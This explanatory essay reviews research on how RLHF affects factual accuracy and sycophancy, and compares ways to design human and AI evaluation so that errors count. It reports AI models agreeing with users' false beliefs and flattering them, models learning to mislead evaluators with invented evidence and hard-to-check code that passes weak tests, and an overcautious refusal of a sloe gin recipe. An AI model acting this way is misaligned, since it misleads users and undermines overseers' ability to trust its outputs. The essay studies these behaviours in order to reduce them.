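Before RLHF, a language model already has some chance of giving each possible answer to a prompt. Training raises the chances of answers with high rewards. Developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, because unlimited training on a reward model can produce odd text that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this compromise:

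new chance of an answer = old chance × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number β is the optimisation pressure, which is how much the reward counts compared with staying close to the original model.

Suppose a model gives the wrong date in 20% of its answers to a question, and 60% of voters prefer the wrong answer, perhaps because it sounds more confident. The Bradley–Terry model converts this 60:40 vote into a reward gap of 0.41, so each extra unit of β multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 1.5. The table also shows the reverse case, where 60% prefer the correct answer.

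| Pressure (β) | Wrong answers if voters lean towards the wrong version | Wrong answers if voters lean towards the correct version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

If the votes split evenly, the share stays at 20% however strong the pressure is. An error that nobody notices therefore spreads if it tends to come with something voters like, but not by itself.

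A weak preference for the truth can also be enough to remove an error. Even if only a fifth of voters notice a false date and the rest choose at random, strong training on their votes would nearly eliminate the error.

That is the optimistic case, since voters who miss the error may prefer the wrong answer for its tone or length. A reward model also has to score answers to questions that nobody voted on. It can detect a confident tone in any answer, but a false date only if it has learned the right one. It may therefore reproduce voters' preference for confidence more fully than their dislike of errors. Shapira and colleagues' theory does not cover this problem, because it assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can fit any pattern in them.

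They also tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the reward models scored them all. In roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward.

The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, agreement with the false belief became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Overall, the model agreed with users' mistakes more often after RLHF than before, even though the reward favoured correction on most prompts. A few agreeing responses with very high rewards could explain this, since the exponential gives extreme rewards a lot of influence.

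The effect also depends on how often the model made the error to begin with. If the model in the example gave the wrong date only 1% of the time, a pressure of 5 would raise that to about 7%, not 65%. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little change where a model already answers confidently and correctly regardless of what the user believes.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens on average) by choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test, of which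 there were about 34 per problem.

The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for reading and a DeepSeek model of the same size for programming. They trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot, evaluators had checked programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests each on average. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63).

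Each task had 250 questions. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and none of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

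| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.)

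Correctness barely improved under any of the three rewards. In the programming task, approval and the evaluators' error rate both rose by about 14 points. If correctness stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect programs. With the first reading reward, the error rate rose to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. This increase was much larger than the rise in approval, so the evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers.

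The evaluators were not far from chance even before RLHF, probably because they could read only about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes. After RLHF, 71% and 76% of evaluators got worse under the two reading rewards, as did nine of the ten programmers. They weren't trying less hard, since the programmers spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests.

This is some of the only direct evidence about reasoning and coding errors, which the Hosking experiment hardly covered. After RLHF, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their evidence looked better, although some of it was invented or selective. Faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests that evaluators wrote. Training seems to have removed flaws that people could easily see, such as self-contradiction, and left less visible ones.

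Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward given only for correct answers. The models then gave correct answers more often, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. This suggests that the problem came from the choice of reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The models are small and old, and the evaluators judged whether an answer was correct, not which of two answers they preferred. The programming reward used no human judgement during training, so that part of the study shows the effect of a weak automatic test that resembles hurried human checking.

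### A reward model without the passage

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) raises a more serious objection to the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. The language model did receive the passage, but the code cut it so short that, in about 86–88% of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

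A model in this position can learn to write arguments that sound right, but not to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, the model ended up choosing the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage explains most of the improvement.

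Wen's team defended omitting the passage by arguing that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help deciding which argument was right. They accept that RLHF could teach models to mislead people, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

The result for human evaluators holds despite this objection. People who had the passage approved more wrong answers after RLHF, so a model did become more convincing by training against a reward model that couldn't check its answers against the passage. But the study no longer shows that ordinary RLHF does this, because developers would normally give a reward model the text that an answer is about.

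Chandna and colleagues' result also suggests that preference votes carry some information about correctness, since a reward model built from ordinary votes raised accuracy by 23 points once it had the source. But two-option reading questions are a favourable case, because the prompt contains the evidence. A reward model scoring a biography or a travel guide has no such text to compare the answer with.

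The re-examination covers only one of the three conditions, and nobody repeated the human study, so we don't know whether people would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers more convincing than the wrong answers from before training. In the programming task, the code cut short about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would partly explain why they became harder to read, but nobody has tested this.

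### Truthfulness and tone after preference training

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured the truthfulness of four models, with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, before and after training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with a reward model and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

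They tested truthfulness with a version of TruthfulQA that has 817 questions with four or five possible answers each. Accuracy fell by an average of 25% (apparently relative to the original accuracy, not 25 percentage points) across the models and both methods. But most of the fall came from the first step, when the models imitated preferred responses, rather than from learning which of two responses people liked better.

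Imitation could lower accuracy even if every rater had perfect judgement. The better of two poor responses may still contain false statements, and a model trained to copy it will learn to write similar ones. The result is therefore a reason for caution about training models to imitate preferred responses, but it is weaker evidence that the preferences themselves rewarded false statements. Li and colleagues expected larger models to show similar trends but didn't test any, and the models they did test are far weaker than current ones.

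Hosking and colleagues examined whether training on human preferences affects a model's tone. Crowdworkers tend to miss more errors in assertive answers, so a model that becomes more assertive in training may become harder to check. The researchers compared Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B. People rated Llama 2's answers as more assertive than Command's at the same quality score. Llama 2's tone also changed more when the researchers asked for a cautious or authoritative style.

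This is only a hint that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary. The two models come from different companies and differ in size and training data. Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, though not with the same kind of reinforcement learning, so the comparison isn't between a model trained on human preferences and one that wasn't. Llama 2 also wasn't always assertive. When prompted for a way to make sloe gin, with no instruction about tone, it produced a warning that this might be illegal and a suggestion to buy something else.

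Command's results also show that a high score doesn't require an equally assertive tone. A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one with RLHF and one without, then count the factual errors and measure the tone of both.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The same risk appeared in a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

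OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which are simple preference scores from the person who asked the question. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

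OpenAI released the new version after automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, so testing whether users approved was unlikely to expose the problem.

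OpenAI gives no figures on false statements, so the episode isn't direct evidence about factual errors. It does show that the balance between reward signals matters, because adding a new approval signal changed the model's behaviour even though correctness was already rewarded. OpenAI's account doesn't include the weight given to each signal. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress, and it promised to treat hallucination as a reason to block future releases.

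### Training on separate error labels

If the trouble is that one score mixes many qualities, developers could reward each quality separately. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this with T5-large, a small model even then. It answered questions with the help of supplied passages, and workers highlighted three kinds of fault in its answers:

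- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences
- facts that were wrong or that the passages didn't support
- missing information, judged for the answer as a whole

The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error. The factuality model, for example, gave +1 to each sentence it judged free of factual errors and −1 to the others. During reinforcement learning, the researchers summed the three rewards with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. For comparison, they trained another copy of the language model by ordinary RLHF, using pairwise preferences from the same workers.

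| Training | Sentences flagged for factual errors | Parts flagged as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 25.1% | 48.7% |
| One preference reward | 21.9% | 51.8% |
| Three separate rewards | 18.4% | 48.7% |

Ordinary RLHF reduced factual errors and made irrelevance slightly worse. The Hosking experiment would suggest the opposite, since irrelevance lowered ratings there far more than false statements did. The instructions probably explain the difference. Wu and colleagues told workers to choose between answers based on all the errors they could find. The workers also had the passages to check against, so many of the "factual" errors were inconsistency errors.

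Training with separate rewards reduced factual errors further. The table is biased towards this method because the reward models that flagged the errors were also used to train it, but people who marked errors by hand in answers to 200 questions also found the fewest factual errors in its answers. The improvement in accuracy hardly showed in people's overall preferences. When the researchers asked people to compare the two trained models, 30.5% preferred separate rewards, 24.5% preferred ordinary RLHF and the rest saw no difference. The gap between the two percentages is small enough that it could be chance.

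Wu and colleagues then removed one reward at a time. On a different set of questions, the share of sentences flagged for factual errors was 26.5% before training and 17.5% after training with all three rewards. Training without the factuality reward raised the share to 36.0%. The remaining rewards did not favour false statements, but the model learned to answer directly, without drawing on the passages, because shorter answers contained less irrelevant material. This is the clearest demonstration that leaving an error out of the reward can make it more common.

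The weights create a similar trade-off. Giving relevance a higher weight produced shorter answers with more factual errors and less complete information, and a lower weight did the reverse. Developers who use separate rewards still have to decide how much each type of error matters, but they do so openly when they choose the weights, whereas the weights in a preference score depend on whatever the raters noticed and cared about.

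The separate labels were also easier to learn from. The preference reward model picked the answer that people preferred in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. The factuality model judged 77.8% of sentences correctly, although the two figures measure different tasks. Marking errors took longer per answer, since in about six minutes a worker either annotated one answer for errors or compared four answers with one another.

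### Rewarding factual accuracy directly

By 2025, researchers could replace many human error labels with automatic fact-checks, and reasoning models gave them a new reason to do so. These models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, had improved quickly in mathematics and programming through training that rewarded correct solutions. But *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found that two of them made more unsupported claims than similar models without that training. Web searches supported 55.0% of the claims in DeepSeek-V3's long answers but only 44.7% of those in the answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B and the reasoning model QwQ 32B, the figures were 51.4% and 38.3%.

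The researchers suspect that the training focused on logical problems rather than facts. If so, rewarding one kind of correctness doesn't automatically improve another. The comparison can't prove this, because each pair of models may differ in other ways.

To reward facts in long answers, Chen and colleagues used software that splits an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. They reduced the time for checking one answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, fast enough to use during training. Their full reward has three parts:

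reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims and F is the number of supported claims. The first part rewards precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail, and the third is a language model's judgment of overall quality and relevance. The weights λ and μ set how much the last two parts count.

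Suppose λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1. An answer that makes ten relevant claims, nine of them supported, and beats the reference answer scores 0.82 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.94. An answer that makes ten supported claims with little relevance to the question, and loses to the reference, scores 0.91 + 0.02 = 0.93. The relevance bonus therefore slightly outweighs the penalty for one unsupported claim in ten.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of this reward and tested it on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

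| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

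Rewarding facts alone encouraged padding. The model with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate, because it filled its answers with true but general statements. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law. A person giving a preference score would probably have marked this answer down, since overall judgements are good at catching irrelevance. The two kinds of reward can therefore offset each other's weaknesses.

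Adding the relevance reward lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate above 50%. The gains in accuracy are large, but even the main version made about 11 unsupported claims per answer. Some of these may be true, since the search can fail to find support for a true claim. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results because they considered it too expensive, at an estimated $4 per answer. Training and testing used the same general fact-checking method, though with different models doing the checking, so some of the improvement could come from answers that suit the method.

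Later work differs mainly in how strictly it penalizes errors and how it avoids empty answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two existing rewards. One is a precision score with added terms for detail and relevance, much like Chen's. The other is all-or-nothing, so an answer loses the reward if the check finds any factual inconsistency.

These rewards create different incentives. Suppose each claim a model makes has an independent 95% chance of being true. Its expected precision is 95% whether it makes five claims or 20. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it earns the reward 77% of the time with five claims but only 36% with 20. The all-or-nothing rule therefore discourages useful detail as well as careless additions.

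One response is to reward an answer for the information it includes. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards both the truth of an answer's claims and its coverage of a checklist of correct facts. It builds the checklist in advance from the original model's existing knowledge, so training needs no web searches. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) lists the information that a good answer to each question should contain. It argues that ordinary fact-checks score only the claims a model makes. A model can do well on them by saying very little, though this would usually lower its preference score.

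## How can human evaluation be designed so that factual errors count?

Crowdworkers missed most factual errors even with a checklist and an instruction to look facts up. A better evaluation has to help people find the errors, and someone then has to decide how much each error should count against an answer. Several designs, which vary widely in cost, help people find errors, but none of them settles how much each error should count.

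### Separate groups for errors and overall quality

Hosking and colleagues had one group of annotators give overall scores and another check for errors, paying £0.30 per pair of answers for scores and £0.60 for error checks. At these rates, four judgements of each kind per pair would cost £1,200 for overall scores on 1,000 pairs, £2,400 for error checks, or £3,600 for both.

An evaluator could save £1,200 by using the overall scores from the error form, but going through the checklist probably makes people give errors more weight. That makes the scores a worse measure of what ordinary users like, though possibly more useful to an evaluator who wants errors to count.

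Separating the groups doesn't help annotators notice factual errors, such as a wrong date. To catch these, Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained, well-motivated annotators or combining several people's answers more carefully.

### One sentence at a time, with an AI assistant

Checkers can also work through an answer in small pieces. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters with training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth. Then 475 people from Prolific used the web to check the sentences.

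The annotators got through about 25 sentences an hour. Individually, they matched the trained raters' label 75.1% of the time, and the majority label of five or six annotators matched it 80.6% of the time. These figures measure agreement on all sentences, including true ones, so they aren't error detection rates. If most sentences are true, an annotator who never marks an error can still score well.

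An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro did better, at 87.7%. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% agreed, people beat it by 71.3% to 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. (The researchers picked the 62% cut-off using the same data, which flatters the result a little.)

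They then tested whether people would do better on the 280 hard sentences if they could see some of the AI's work. Nine groups saw different parts of it, and a tenth group saw none of it.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
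| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure in each row is calculated from the others.) Raters over-trusted the full output. It helped them when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong they did much worse than people working alone, despite several warnings that it could mislead them. A bonus for accuracy didn't fix this. Showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts avoided over-trust but didn't help them when the AI was right.

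Raters who saw only the evidence benefited from the AI's searching without adopting its mistakes. This gain is less certain than the over-trust, because its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after correcting for the nine kinds of help tested. In a larger repeat, the AI combined with people who saw the evidence reached 91.3% on the full set, but many of those people may already have had practice.

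Practice mattered a lot. In a later round with the same pool, people working alone reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1%, though some weaker raters may have left. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference to accuracy, and showing people the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence score, lowered it. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore be useless or harmful a few months later, so evaluators would have to keep testing it. Today's fact-checking assistants are presumably wrong less often than this one, but that gives raters even less reason to question them.

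### Search tools for AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave such judges a web-based fact-checker and a way to run code. To test the judges on facts, they generated 100 pairs of long answers and planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name or date, in one answer of each pair.

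Three people without special expertise also judged the pairs. They called 18% of them ties, and in the rest they chose the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time. They would get roughly this result if they spotted an error in about half the pairs and guessed in the others.

GPT-4o chose the right answer 63% of the time when simply asked which was better, and 81% of the time with the fact-checker. With a long prompt that told it to write its own answer first, it scored 78% without the fact-checker and 80% with it, a difference that could easily be chance on 100 pairs. The long prompt alone therefore helped almost as much as the fact-checker's web search. Tools helped far more on hard programming problems, where they raised GPT-4o's score with the long prompt from 38% to 72%. The 38% is worse than guessing, perhaps because GPT-4o favoured the style of the incorrect programs, which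 another GPT-4 model had written.

The judges lost less than two percentage points on tasks that the tools weren't meant for. But a judge with a fact-checker can give facts too much weight. When one answer refused a dangerous request and the other complied, a judge sometimes checked the facts and picked the more accurate answer, although it should have picked the refusal.

### Experts and a rubric for each prompt

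Subject experts notice errors that crowdworkers miss, but they disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct, and pairs of physicians agreed on 80–89% of answers, depending on the model. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts judged the broader question of which of two research reports was better, and agreed 71.4% of the time. After allowing for chance, agreement was about 0.61 for correctness and 0.43 for preference. The two studies cover different subjects and kinds of answers, but experts probably agree more when the question is narrower.

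A rubric narrows the question further by listing criteria for one prompt, with points for each. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or nearly ten per conversation.

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a scoring method in which each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader adds up the points for every criterion that an answer meets, divides by the total of the positive points, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. In one example, a clinician says that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure.

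| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | no | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Gives specific doses of clotting factor | +8 | no | 0 |

The answer gets −3 out of a possible 25, so its score is 0. A reader might have liked its sensible advice, but the physicians had decided in advance that the rest of an answer could not make up for leaving out the emergency call.

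On HealthBench's 1,000 hardest conversations, Ravichandran and colleagues list GPT-5 at 0.46, Grok 3 at 0.23 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.02. (Their employer's medical assistant tops the list at 0.68, a score that needs independent confirmation.) These models are now old, and the scores don't measure factuality alone, because accuracy is one of five categories of criteria, alongside completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions.

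A rubric also works best for errors that its writers foresaw. The criterion "says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" will catch a wrong year, but not an invented story about the lifts. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries against 41,180 criteria written by physicians, who anticipated many faults. About 30% of the criteria describe content to avoid. To catch an unexpected falsehood, the rubric needs a general accuracy criterion, and the grader again has to check the facts.

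GPT-4.1, the usual grader in HealthBench, meets the fairly low standard of agreeing with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts on whether answers met shared criteria. The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met about 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would disagree in about 35% of cases.

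Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly help, since differences in overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Clearer prompts might help a little, since the odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain.

Results for other AI graders are mixed. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader agreed with a majority of physicians slightly more closely than individual physicians agreed with their colleagues. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found no off-the-shelf model that matched physician agreement on all five tasks. Claude was the harshest grader on one task and the most lenient on another, so evaluators can't use a single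 correction for a model's strictness across tasks.

### What the designs cost

Writing rubrics takes expert time. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that clinicians spent 919 hours on 3,108 rubrics, or about $29.50 each at $100 an hour. OpenAI's o3 wrote rubrics for about two cents each, apparently without making the rankings less reliable in later experiments. Rubrics in some subjects take experts far longer, and one legal rubric for *ExpertLongBench* (2025) took over ten hours.

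The next table gives rough estimates for 1,000 prompts with two answers each.

| Design | First 1,000 pairs | New answers to the same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers give overall scores | £1,200 | full cost again |
| Crowdworkers complete an error checklist | £2,400 | full cost again |
| Crowdworkers check every sentence | about £41,000 | full cost again |
| AI checks first, crowdworkers check doubtful sentences | about £10,000, plus computing | full cost again |
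| Subject experts choose the better answer | about $150,000 | full cost again |
| Clinicians write rubrics, AI grades | about $29,500, plus computing | computing only |

Each row except the rubrics assumes four human judgements. The sentence checks assume ten sentences per answer, pay of £13 an hour as in the Hosking experiment, and the working speeds in the DeepMind study, where about 15% of sentences were doubtful. The expert row uses the 15 to 30 minutes per question that experts reported in Xu and colleagues' study, and the clinicians' pay of $100 an hour. Using one expert per pair would cut that row's cost to about $37,500.

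Writing rubrics is a lot of work for a single comparison, but a developer who tests every new model on the same prompts can reuse them. Rubrics are much less practical for a public site where each visitor types a new prompt. The AI-first design takes less work there, and an evaluator who only wants each model's error rate can check a sample of answers. About 700 answers are enough to estimate a 20% error rate to within three percentage points, provided the checkers find the errors.

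### Who sets the weights?

Even if checking were perfect, evaluators would still have to decide how much each fault matters. Suppose someone asks how to spend a Monday in an unfamiliar city. Answer A describes six places in lively detail but includes a museum that is closed on Mondays. Answer B plainly lists three places, all open that day. The scores, out of 10, are invented.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
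|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 9 |
| Completeness | 9 | 6 |
| Clarity | 9 | 7 |
| Weighted sum (40%, 40%, 20%) | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Minimum accuracy of 8 | fails | passes |

A ranks first under the weighted sum, but B ranks first under the minimum standard. Reporting the three scores side by side does not produce a winner, because each answer scores higher on at least one of them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that in a weighted sum, an answer can miss a critical criterion and recover the points by meeting easier ones. Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because several minor points of style can then outweigh factual correctness (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026). In the Monday example, B wins if accuracy counts for more than about 47% of the total and the rest is still split two to one, but the scores don't show whether accuracy should count for 40% or 50%.

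Criteria with equal weights may not have equal influence on the overall score. If clarity scores range from 2 to 9 and accuracy scores only from 7 to 9, clarity will decide most comparisons. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in AI judges' scores.

Developers can set the weight of each criterion by hand or learn it from preference data. If raters overlook false statements, the learned weights will give accuracy too little importance. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats weights as claims about importance, which evaluators can test by asking a panel of experts how essential each criterion is and comparing the experts' ranking with the ranking by weight.

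*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of a winning answer can depend heavily on which qualities a judge prioritizes. In the study, 21 AI judges compared pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities. Two were excluded because their verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. Among the other 19, judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of separate qualities. Seven people who judged 23 selected cases showed a similar pattern, with 92.3% agreement on separate qualities and 62.1% on the winner. But AI judges who chose different winners agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, so changing how much weight each quality gets would not resolve many of their disagreements about facts.

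A minimum standard stops good writing from making up for a serious error. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an answer no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes a similarly strict medical test, PhysicianBench, in which an answer must pass every checkpoint for a case, while HealthBench Professional gives partial credit.

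Deciding which facts are essential is difficult. A museum's opening days are essential to a Monday itinerary and the year it was built isn't, but a threshold on average accuracy treats an error in either the same way. A rule that fails an answer for one essential error also magnifies disagreement between checkers, since one disputed verdict can move the answer from first place to last. A refusal passes any test that only checks for false statements, so the standard must also require some useful content.

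Reporting the scores side by side leaves these decisions to the reader. A hospital and a travel company can look at the same results and choose different models. But a leaderboard has to put one model first, and training usually needs a single reward, so someone still has to combine the scores. Arena's adjustable factuality weight is a compromise that at least makes the choice of weight visible.

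The rule for combining scores may matter less than this example suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed the weights and the method of combining them, and found no consistent improvement. If one answer is better on every criterion, it will score higher under any positive weights. The rule matters when the more accurate answer is worse on another criterion, which is also when voters are most likely to reward a false answer.

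### Why keep the overall preference?

Judges using a checklist can find only the faults it lists. The ten errors on the Hosking checklist explained only a small part of why answers fell short of a perfect rating. An answer can be accurate and relevant but condescending, or give a beginner advice suited to an expert. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that judges who look only at correctness may miss what separates an excellent answer from a merely correct one.

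Models also develop faults that nobody has thought to list. The warning about the sycophantic GPT-4o update came from testers' general impressions, not from a specific test. Similarly, Hou and colleagues argue that training on pairwise preferences lets models learn behaviour that is hard to specify.

The person who wrote the prompt also knows what they wanted. An outside expert can tell that an itinerary is accurate but not that the traveller hates museums. Knowing their own tastes doesn't help the traveller notice that a museum is closed, so it is best to have different people judge accuracy and preference. The traveller could choose between answers, see any errors that the checkers had confirmed, and then choose again. The first choice would record which answer appealed to them, and a changed choice would show that the errors mattered to the person relying on the answer.
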